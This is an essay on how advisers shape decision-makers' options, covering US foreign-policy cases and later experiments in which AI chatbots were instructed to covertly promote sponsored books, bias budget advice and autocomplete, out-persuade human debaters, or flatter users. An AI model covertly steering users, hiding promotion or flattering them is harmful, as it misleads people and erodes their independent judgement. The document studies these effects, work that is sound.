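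A list of options can include one that nobody has prepared. In July 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing that the United States should cut its losses in Vietnam and negotiate a way out. Later that month Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave Johnson three options. He covered withdrawal in a single sentence, which warned that the terms would almost certainly humiliate the United States, but he gave numbers, dates and units for troop increases. Officials did not keep withdrawal from the president altogether, but it had one senior advocate and, in these two papers, no comparable plan. This makes it a good candidate for a nondecision, though a historian would need to know whether any department ever planned a withdrawal in the same detail.

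It is unclear who kept withdrawal from becoming a serious option in Vietnam. Gelb and Betts subtitled their book *The System Worked* because they thought the government had done what its presidents wanted, which was to avoid losing. They also say that the middle option placated both hawks and doves inside the government. On this reading, officials knew that Johnson did not want to be the president who lost Vietnam, and they wrote papers to suit him rather than to steer him away from withdrawal. But the papers would look the same if it was the officials who could not accept defeat.

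### Nixon, Kissinger and the options system

Henry Kissinger was a Harvard professor when Richard Nixon chose him as national security adviser. In a memorandum to Nixon of 27 December 1968, before either man took office, he condemned the practice of "setting up extreme alternatives as straw men" to support the one course that officials favoured, and promised to end it. The text is in the State Department's documentary volume *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*.

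Kissinger thought both earlier systems had failed the president. Johnson had made decisions with his main advisers at a "Tuesday lunch" that had no agenda. The advisers often knew too little about the subject and sometimes left without agreeing on what they had decided. Dwight Eisenhower had held formal meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for foreign and military policy, with full papers, but these took too much of everyone's time. Kissinger proposed to give the president "all the realistic alternatives", the costs and benefits of each, and the views of every department concerned. A Review Group would check each paper before the council saw it, to frame the issues rather than produce a compromise "which hides alternatives".

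The same memorandum put Kissinger in charge of the process. He would set the agenda under the president's direction and in consultation with the secretary of state. He would also chair the Review Group, which judged whether a paper deserved the council's attention and whether it left out any relevant alternative. His planning staff could also write its own studies before the departments knew that the president was interested in a subject. Nixon approved the plan within days. The main thing he struck out was a role for the director of central intelligence.

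Melvin Laird, Nixon's choice for secretary of defense, objected to the plan in his January 1969 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense-Designate Laird to the President's Assistant*. He wrote that it would create a "closed loop" in which all intelligence reached the president through Kissinger and his staff, who would also have the main right to start studies and decide which issues came up. Laird wanted every council member to be able to put an issue on the agenda, with only the president able to stop it. Kissinger later called the letter a smoke screen and said that Laird had really wanted only the right to propose studies and a seat at meetings for the director of central intelligence, both easy to grant.

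*The Nixon Administration National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 1999) records a discussion, thirty years later, among people who had worked in the system or dealt with it. Philip Odeen, who joined Kissinger's staff in 1971, said that the staff wrote long, detailed instructions for each study and were expected to make sure that "our options and our alternatives" were considered. They were willing to consider others, he said, but "were not just coordinating". So the people who checked whether a list of options was complete were also competing to have their own options chosen. Winston Lord, another staff member, recalled that State Department officials suspected Kissinger and his staff of adding their own views on top of whatever the departments sent the president, and he thought the officials were right.

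Lord also said that the White House ordered so many studies in early 1969 partly because Nixon and Kissinger wanted the analysis, and partly to keep the departments busy so that the two of them could get on with foreign policy. American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia article *National Security Council* reports that officials in the departments suspected the second motive at the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal loses control when she has too much to read. Nixon and Kissinger seem to have put that burden on their advisers instead.

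In March 1971, Senator Stuart Symington alleged on the Senate floor that Kissinger had replaced Nixon as the decision-maker in foreign policy, and that his power came from the National Security Council's committees, according to *Rogue Counselors* (Weiss, 2016), an undergraduate thesis based on papers in the Nixon archive. Even the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon's Transformation of the National Security Council* (2014) says that the adviser came to control a good deal of policymaking because he set the agendas and controlled the flow of information.

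Most of the evidence suggests that Nixon himself wanted this arrangement. Andrew Goodpaster, a general who helped design the system, told Daalder and Destler that "control" was the wrong word for what Nixon had in mind, because he meant to conduct foreign policy himself. The State Department fought to keep control of the agenda and the committees, and Nixon overruled it. Less than two weeks after taking office, he wrote to Kissinger asking how to establish relations with China, so the president himself raised the question behind his most famous initiative. He also chose a secretary of state, William Rogers, whom Lord described as a loyal friend who would keep a distrusted department busy with secondary matters. Humphrey and Keefer, who edited the documentary volume, write that Nixon and Kissinger both wanted the president to keep control through the council's staff.

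Kissinger seems to have added a practice of his own by making himself the only channel between Nixon and the staff. Daniel Davidson, who served on the staff in 1969, said that Kissinger tried from the beginning to keep Nixon from becoming attached to anyone else on it. Lord agreed that only Kissinger was in the room when the president wanted advice. These accounts come from former subordinates, some of whom had reason to resent him, but they agree. Kissinger's control still had limits, because Laird had his own department, knew how to use it, and kept the defence budget largely out of the staff's reach.

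It is harder to say whether Kissinger's choice of options changed Nixon's decisions. Nixon had strong views on China, Russia and Vietnam and spent a great deal of time on them. Kissinger probably had more influence on subjects that bored the president, which fewer memoirs cover.

### Afghanistan and the inflated request

The technique that Kissinger condemned was still in use forty years later. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, asked President Obama for 40,000 more troops. His other options were 10,000 to 11,000, mostly to train Afghan forces, and 85,000 for a larger campaign against the insurgents. The midpoint of that range is just under 48,000, so 40,000 looked moderate. If the options had run from zero to 40,000, then 40,000 would have been the extreme option.

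The White House was not fooled. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had used the same arrangement in a review of the war earlier that year, and Bob Woodward wrote in *Obama's Wars* (2010) that "everyone recognized this for the stunt it was". But a president who recognises the trick still needs another option and usually has to ask the same people for it. According to Woodward, Vice President Biden and General James Cartwright, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, worked out a plan for about 20,000 troops. Woodward reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, resisted sending it to the White House.

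Obama only partly escaped his advisers' options. He sent 30,000 troops to Afghanistan, most of what the military wanted, and announced that they would begin to leave after 18 months. Woodward reports that Obama dictated a six-page statement of the strategy himself. Drafting his own alternative took months of meetings and a large share of his time, an effort presidents make for few decisions.

The review also damaged trust between the White House and the military. According to The National Interest's summary of an article by Rosa Brooks, a White House official said that the president's staff had felt manipulated by a military with an interest in a bigger war. Officers came to believe that the White House treated every request as political. A former official said that if the military thinks a mission needs 50,000 troops and knows that the White House cuts every figure in half, it will ask for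 100,000.

As long as the military doubles its requests and the White House halves them, the mission may get about the 50,000 troops it needs. But neither side can safely stop on its own. A new commander who honestly asks for 50,000 will get 25,000. If the White House trusts the military and approves a request in full, it will send twice as many troops as anyone wanted. Each side also loses the ability to tell an honest figure from a padded one, much as exact figures lose their meaning in Crawford and Sobel's model. The National Interest left open whether relations had become this bad, and the account rests largely on what former officials told one writer. They described a habit on both sides but did not identify any request that the military had actually doubled.

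### The extreme option that a president chose

Padding a list with extreme options works only if the adviser can predict what the decision-maker will refuse. On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike outside Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who commanded his country's operations abroad. The New York Times reported the next day that military officials had included killing him as the most extreme option on the list they gave President Trump, and had not expected him to take it. According to the report, Trump first chose air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani, and the officials were stunned.

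The story relied on unnamed officials, who had an obvious reason to distance themselves from a decision that many people feared would start a war. The administration defended the killing as a way to stop attacks on Americans, which suggests that Trump chose it deliberately and not because of how the options were presented. NBC News then reported, also citing unnamed officials, that Trump had approved the killing seven months earlier on condition that Iran caused an American's death. If so, the option was hardly filler, and the officers had less reason to be surprised.

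Both reports could be true, since a president can approve an option in principle and still surprise the officers who list it months later by choosing it. If the first is right, the officers misjudged what the president would accept and had to carry out an attack that they may have thought unwise. Leaving the option out would have avoided that risk, but it would also have meant deciding for the president what he could consider. They could also have included it and told him plainly that they advised against it.

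### Krasner's defence of the president's power

The idea that officials trap presidents was already popular by 1972. Scholars such as Richard Neustadt and Graham Allison had described foreign policy as the outcome of bargaining among departments, each defending its budget and independence. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) replied that this view was misleading and dangerous. Voters can sensibly punish a president only if he is responsible for what his government does. If the bureaucracy decides, elections are pointless and leaders have an excuse for every failure.

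Krasner's main argument was that the president largely creates the pressures around him. The president appoints department heads, who tend to share his beliefs, and he can dismiss them. He also decides whose advice he hears. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose post as attorney general did not entitle him to a say. A president also affects each department's budget, tasks and morale. Krasner accepted that some options never reach the president and that the president considers others only briefly, but thought this happened only when the president was not paying attention. He wrote that a president who pays attention can compel officials to give him alternatives, and that what a president pays attention to depends on his own values.

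He tested this on the missile crisis, which Allison had used as his main example. Kennedy's advisers considered six responses to the Soviet missiles in Cuba:

- doing nothing
- diplomatic pressure
- a secret approach to Fidel Castro
- an invasion
- an air strike on the missiles alone
- a naval blockade

Krasner thought the most important decision in the Cuban missile crisis was to drop the first two options, and that Kennedy dropped them because they did not interest him. A different president might have chosen differently. On 27 October Kennedy also overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site that had shot down an American plane.

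The air strike fits Krasner's argument less well. The Air Force had a plan for about 500 sorties in support of an invasion, although there were only some 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a smaller strike would destroy them all. By the time Kennedy chose the blockade, the smaller strike was effectively no longer an option. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Even a very attentive president had therefore chosen from options limited by an error, which nobody seems to have intended.

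Krasner conceded that a president may have to accept the options his officials have ready when time is short. He doubted that the error changed the outcome, since Robert Kennedy disliked the idea of a surprise attack that resembled Pearl Harbor, and the president had learned to distrust military estimates after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. A blockade also left the president free to order a strike later. These are good reasons to think he would have chosen the blockade anyway, but they don't prove it.

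Nixon's case strongly supports Krasner, since the system that gave Kissinger his position existed because the president wanted it. *Organizing Mistrust* (Tallo, 2025), a dissertation that compares leaders in India, Turkey and the United States, similarly argues that leaders arrange their advisers according to how far they trust the permanent officials. Nixon shut these officials out to avoid sabotage, while George H. W. Bush trusted them and brought them in. Both presidents chose how much influence the officials would have, although Tallo adds that a politically weak leader may not be able to risk a fight with them.

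Vietnam is less clear. Johnson gave the war a great deal of attention, so by Krasner's rule his values should have prevailed. Krasner thought they had, and blamed the war on the Cold War beliefs and overconfidence of Kennedy and Johnson. He noted that by 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense was arguing for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military, contrary to what their departments' interests would predict. But Johnson's beliefs about the consequences of withdrawal came partly from his advisers. If their papers had led him to see withdrawal as humiliation, his values were partly their work. Krasner's essay offers no way to separate Johnson's own values from his advisers' influence, which is the problem that interested Lukes.

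Krasner's claim about attention is also hard to refute. If a president ignores a subject and officials decide it, Krasner attributes this to the president's priorities. But a president cannot attend to an option he has never heard of, and what he thinks is important depends partly on which papers reach his desk.

A former official gave almost the opposite account in a 1976 essay in VQR, an American quarterly. He wrote that subordinates shape every decision before it reaches the president, usually making the final choice inevitable. Vietnam was his classic example, and he thought Nixon's opening to China might be an exception. He counted at least 600 senior officials between the White House and the rest of the bureaucracy, and thought they made a hundred equally important decisions for each one a president announced.

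"Inevitable" is too strong, since Obama's deadline and Kennedy's veto show that presidents sometimes refuse what their advisers want. But the essay and Krasner disagree less than they seem to. Krasner may be right about the few subjects a president studies closely, and the former official about the rest. If the official's estimate of a hundred to one is roughly right, most decisions concern subjects the president doesn't study closely.

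### Making advisers argue in front of the principal

A president who cannot attend to everything might arrange for his advisers to expose one another's omissions. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that advisers who support different policies argue for them before the president, who then decides. Weber's councils of experts worked on a similar principle, but George thought a fair debate would not happen by itself. He contrasted multiple advocacy with ordinary bargaining among departments, in which nobody manages the debate and the best-placed department may win.

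George gave the executive three tasks. He must make sure that someone argues for each of the interesting options, bringing in people from outside if necessary. He must make up for differences in the advisers' resources, so that a large department does not win because it has more analysts. He must also watch for breakdowns in the process, of which George listed nine kinds, and correct them before they affect his choice.

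Kissinger's 1968 memorandum promised something close to multiple advocacy, but the contest between his staff and the State Department was uneven from the start. Samuel Lewis, who had worked at both the NSC and the State Department, told Daalder and Destler that the department had no presidential appointees in its key posts for six to eight months, while Kissinger quickly filled his staff with able and loyal people. Kissinger also managed the debate while competing in it. Multiple advocacy needs a manager who does not mind which option wins, and a president may find it hard to get good work from someone so detached, or to resist asking him what he thinks.

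Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, replied at once that the scheme had limits and costs. These cases show some of the costs. A debate takes the principal's time, which was Kissinger's complaint about Eisenhower's system. It also lets more people learn of secret plans. Nixon could hardly have prepared his opening to China in front of rival departments, and the leak of McChrystal's request made Obama's staff feel trapped. Tallo notes that officials who learn of a policy they oppose can leak it or distort the information they pass on. Advocates may also exaggerate because each expects the others to.

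A debate helps least when all the advocates share a belief. The former official who wrote in VQR thought this was normal in American foreign policy, because a generation of officials had learned the same lessons from the Second World War and never questioned them. A president advised by such officials could hold a fair debate over whether to send 40,000 troops or 85,000 without hearing anyone doubt that the war was worth fighting. George's provision for outsiders is meant to solve this, but the president has to know which shared belief the outsiders should question.

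Multiple advocacy seems most useful when a decision is important, informed people disagree about it, and it is neither urgent nor very secret. The Afghan review met most of these conditions. Biden and Cartwright's smaller plan was the kind of rival option that George wanted, but it took a vice president to get it prepared, and a cabinet secretary without Biden's access would probably have failed.

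### What the documents can settle

Case histories are the best evidence of how advisers control options and what they intend. Lord said that some of the many studies Nixon ordered in 1969 were meant to keep the departments busy, which the number of studies alone could not have revealed. Laird's papers include a page of notes, in an unidentified hand, on whether to tell Kissinger that his plan was "totally unacceptable" or to go around him to the president. The letter Laird sent was much politer, and anyone who had only the letter would have underestimated the conflict.

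These sources are much worse at showing how often such things happen. Writers study Vietnam because it was a disaster, and they rarely write books about fair lists of options that led to sensible decisions. The surviving records also over-represent subjects that presidents cared about, which probably makes presidents look more powerful than they usually are.

A single case cannot show what the principal would have chosen with different advice. Comparing two cases helps a little. Haney (2005), in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, describes a study by John Burke and Fred Greenstein of two presidents who faced similar problems in Vietnam. Eisenhower decided against military intervention in 1954, and Johnson chose it in 1964 and 1965. Burke and Greenstein found that the way each man organised his advisers may have mattered a good deal to how he decided, but that his personal style and the political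 climate also mattered. Because the study compares only two presidents, and their situations differed in at least these three ways, it cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Haney also describes a study in which Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth surveyed a set of international crises. They found that the more faults there were in how an American president and his advisers reached a decision, the more likely it was to turn out badly. The study covers more than a single case, but a difficult crisis could cause both the hurried advice and the bad result. It is also easier to find faults in a decision already known to have failed.

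## Experiments with AI advisers

Researchers can give two copies of one AI system opposite instructions, assign people to them at random, and compare what the two groups decide. Apart from chance, any difference must come from the advice. Historical cases cannot be tested this way, since nobody can rerun 1965 with different memoranda for President Johnson. Most experiments with AI advisers use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some test the adviser's influence on a person's options, while others test its influence on her judgement or opinions.

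### Steering readers to sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others chatted with an assistant running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and warned only one group that the chatbot would promote some books.

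Afterwards they asked the readers which books, if any, the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of their answers that were right, counting readers who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the reader chose | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
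| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A reader who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so putting those books first made little difference. The instruction to promote them had a large effect, which was about the same for all five models.

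This experiment partly meets the option test. Readers in the chat groups drew on the same catalogue but chose differently because the assistant had different instructions. But the instructions changed how the assistant described the books, so the result is mainly evidence about framing. The researchers did not vary which books the assistant left out, so the experiment cannot show the effect of omission.

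The models rarely invented facts. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they often attached warnings to the rivals or described them flatly. Robert McNamara's 1965 paper for Johnson played down withdrawal in much the same way. Readers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the assistant did more to play down the others. This is only an association, since the researchers did not control which techniques appeared in which conversation.

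Following the assistant probably did these readers little harm. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so they suited a reader's request about as well as the books beside them. A real sponsor might pay most to promote whatever earns it the most. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book in every group, which the researchers took as a sign that the persuaded readers really wanted theirs. But about two thirds preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, and people who care so little are easy to steer. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuasive assistant, and hardly changed in the search group.

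An assistant can also steer a buyer by choosing what to ask her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a simulation of 40 shopping cases, in which the sponsored product was the best choice in 16. After a neutral question, a model picked the sponsored product in only those 16 cases. After a question aimed at favouring the sponsored product, it picked that product in 28 cases, including 12 where another product would have suited the shopper better. Every choice stayed within the shopper's budget, so checking the budget would not have revealed the problem. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had called this kind of failure cosmetic alignment. But the shoppers were AI models, and a person might have mentioned what she cared about without being asked.

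Buyers may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products, again without human participants. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message removed the effect in all of them, though this defence did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A table probably helps because it puts every option under the same headings, which makes it harder to praise one and neglect the rest. But a shopper has to think of asking, and only 22 per cent of the readers who used the openly persuasive assistant in the book experiment reported any bias.

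### A mayor's budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, to each play a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. The participants wrote down a first division, sent it to a chatbot for comment, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older model. The researchers had instructed it to take a liberal line, a conservative line or neither, without telling the participants.

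On average, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot moved about 8 per cent of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans who talked with the liberal one moved about 8 per cent the other way. They exchanged about five messages with the chatbot. Shifts like these were mostly larger than those among people who talked with the neutral chatbot.

The experiment comes close to the disagreement test, because the mayors had committed to a figure before the adviser objected. To complete the test, a researcher would also need to know which division the chatbot argued for. The same shift would mean that the mayors nearly gave in if the chatbot argued for moving 10 per cent of the budget, but mostly held out if it argued for moving 40 per cent.

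In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI that, the researchers told them, had learned to do the task, and could change their own. They changed their answers in 33 per cent of cases where the AI disagreed, but in only 0.3 per cent where it agreed. The researchers had made the AI biased, and working with it made participants' own judgements more biased. But people have little reason to hold strong views about a set of faces, and a minister would presumably be harder to sway on her road budget.

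The liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots in the budget experiment used much the same persuasive techniques but framed their arguments differently. For example, the conservative chatbot wrote more about safety and security, and the liberal one wrote more about fairness. A mayor cannot easily object to such framing, because an appeal to citizens' safety need not contain anything false.

About 54 per cent of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised its bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that they were swayed less than those who did not. The study had few participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were swayed somewhat less on a few questions, but they may also have differed from the rest in education or confidence.

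### Writing with a biased assistant

Some AI tools suggest the next words while a person types. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Another 500 people judged the posts, and those written with this assistant leaned towards the side it favoured. Accepting the suggested phrases would be enough to make the posts lean that way, but the writers' answers to a survey afterwards had also moved in the same direction.

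Later experiments examined why AI writing assistants shift people's opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing without help, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments explain only part of the effect. Opinions also shifted among the people who had the assistant but accepted none of its suggestions, about 30 per cent of those who had it.

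In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. One group then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with biased suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, while those of people who received no suggestions did not change. Most of the group called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

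Williams-Ceci's experiments are the best experimental evidence that an AI adviser can change a person's opinion without an argument that she recognises as one, which is the kind of influence that interested Lukes. Williams-Ceci listed several possible reasons. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from their own words, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments could not separate these explanations. If the first or second is right, the effect may not be unique to AI, since ministers also deliver speeches that their officials have drafted.

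### Against debaters and fundraisers

The largest experiments compare AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments, with 6,923 participants, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

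| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours on average, and were paid more the more persuasive they were. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

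The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims in an ordinary conversation and about 12 under the limit. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded minister.

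In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. People were deciding what to do with real money, though the amount was very small.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversations on policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after their first choice about giving, participants made a new one, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on it.

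The fading of an adviser's influence protects a principal only if she can still reconsider. The donors had already given their money, and a patient who has had an operation or a minister who has signed a contract is in the same position. For a single irreversible decision, the immediate effect is what matters. For the gradual preference shaping that worried Lukes, the 1.9 points matter more. It also matters whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which none of these experiments tested. The studies of biased writing assistants and of the mayors' budgets measured only immediate effects.

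### Why labels and warnings do little

In the book experiment, 55.5 per cent of readers chose a sponsored book when they saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, compared with 61.2 per cent without them. The difference could be due to chance, and the true cut could be as large as about 12 points. Warning people who wrote with a biased assistant had no measurable effect, whether the warning came before the task or just after it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages persuade just as well when they are labelled as AI-written.

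The models promoted sponsored books about as hard with the label as without it, unlike the advisers in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's coin experiment, who exaggerated more after disclosure. However, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers made little use of the disclosure.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The models' techniques may explain why. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a book learns that the praise for it may be inflated, but not that the warnings about the other books may be inflated too, and those warnings were the best predictor of her choice. Crawford and Sobel's minister can correct a figure for a known bias, but a reader cannot correct a caveat about a rival novel in the same way. By this reasoning, a table with the same facts about every book should protect her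 better than a label.

### Advice that fits what people already think

Other evidence suggests that people do not always follow an AI adviser. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on algorithmic advice in public decisions. Participants did not rely on an algorithm more than on a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, they followed advice more readily when it fitted stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence.

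The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that they were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for other people. Where selective adherence occurs, an adviser's record of success overstates its influence, as it does for Barry's lucky official. The advice may still matter to someone who holds a prejudice but would not have acted on it without support.

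People may also choose an adviser because they expect it to agree with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the United States and Britain. A questionnaire measured how much each person cared about values such as achievement, security and kindness to friends and family. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would ask.

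Suppose a woman who puts her family first is considering a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. One adviser tells her to refuse it because being present is how she cares for them. A second also tells her to refuse, but because she will then be free for a bigger job later. A third tells her to accept because the extra money is a way of caring for them. Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but not their decision, in 40 per cent of cases. They chose the first kind, which shared both, in 31 per cent, and the second, which shared only their decision, in 29 per cent.

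People in this study apparently did not want an adviser that just repeated their own view. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some participants who valued family most might have taken the promotion anyway, in which case the third adviser was the one that agreed with them. The study also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any advice changed a decision.

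The preference weakened when participants had to choose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. They could also refuse all three advisers. Across the same six tasks, they did so in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. People guarded the formal right to decide, although the experiments on persuasion suggest that an adviser can have a good deal of influence without it.

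### Advisers that flatter

An AI system may offer no view of its own and mostly agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

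The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 people discussed one of their own quarrels with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who used the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the quarrel. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

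Part of this gap may come from the comparison chatbot, which in the first experiment sided with the forum's readers against the user. The results therefore combine the effects of praise and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two by comparing an agreeable AI with a neutral one, and in two of its studies also with one that challenged the user.

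Flattery does not always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports on 30 decision tasks in which people talked to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, as 85 per cent of 249 experts had predicted, but talking to it seems to have made people's choices less polarised. A chatbot that mostly takes the user's side may still mention points she had not considered, and these may influence her choice more than the praise does.

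When the user depends on the AI for evidence, agreement can do more harm. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule for sequences of numbers (the numbers were all even). Those who worked with a default GPT model became more confident over three rounds, but those who received random sequences that fitted the true rule discovered it nearly five times as often. The chatbot did not have to supply anything false, because examples that fit a user's guess give her no reason to drop it.

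People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it, but they seem to miss it when they are busy. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, people gave highly sycophantic chatbots far higher sycophancy scores than others. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes beginners who worked on technical problems with both a very agreeable chatbot and a less agreeable one. They were largely unaware of the difference, and some blamed their own questions for the poorer help they got. One participant rated the less agreeable chatbot as unreliable after it disputed the participant's mistaken theory.

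A flatterer does not obviously have power. It never disagrees, so it cannot win an open disagreement, and the disagreement test detects no power. A chatbot that endorses whatever the user has done also seems partly under her influence, like the pandering official in Che, Dessein and Kartik's model. Dahl's definition of power does not fit either, because the flatterer is not aiming at any particular outcome.

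But swapping one chatbot for the other changed what people said they would do about their quarrels, which is influence by any ordinary standard. Under Lukes's later definition, this is power, and it belongs mainly to the company that decides how agreeable its system will be. The company can make many quarrels slightly harder to mend without taking a side in any of them, and it gains if users come back.

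Flattery may also build trust that an adviser can use later, as Spinoza's benefactor does. Cheng and colleagues found that trust rose, but they did not test whether people would then follow the flatterer towards something they did not want. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot agree with people for several weeks and then recommend an expensive product.

### Small stakes and planted biases

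The participants in these experiments had almost nothing at stake when they chose an ebook, gave away part of a £1 bonus or divided an imaginary city's money. People probably resist influence more when a mistake would be serious, although American obstetricians influenced patients who had much more at stake. This will be hard to test with AI advisers, because nobody can ethically plant a bias in a chatbot that advises people about real surgery.

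Most participants were paid volunteers from online panels who met the adviser once, for 15 minutes or less. They had to keep talking, whereas a real user can close the window. This probably makes AI advisers look stronger than they are in ordinary use. But the adviser was also a stranger, which may make them look weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and someone who has consulted the same chatbot every day for a year may be easier to influence than anyone in these studies.

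In most of the experiments, the researchers also built in the bias themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who write with an opinionated assistant, calls such a tool an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe. It adds that a supposedly neutral assistant must still choose which arguments and examples to present. In a separate task on little-known political topics, the budget study's neutral chatbot moved both Republicans and Democrats in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support, although nobody had instructed it to.

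Most of these experiments show what an AI adviser can do on someone's instructions. The main exception is flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found in models as companies had released them. In Lukes's terms, the other experiments show a capacity, and only observation of AI advice in ordinary use can show how often anyone exercises it.

### What an informed user would have chosen

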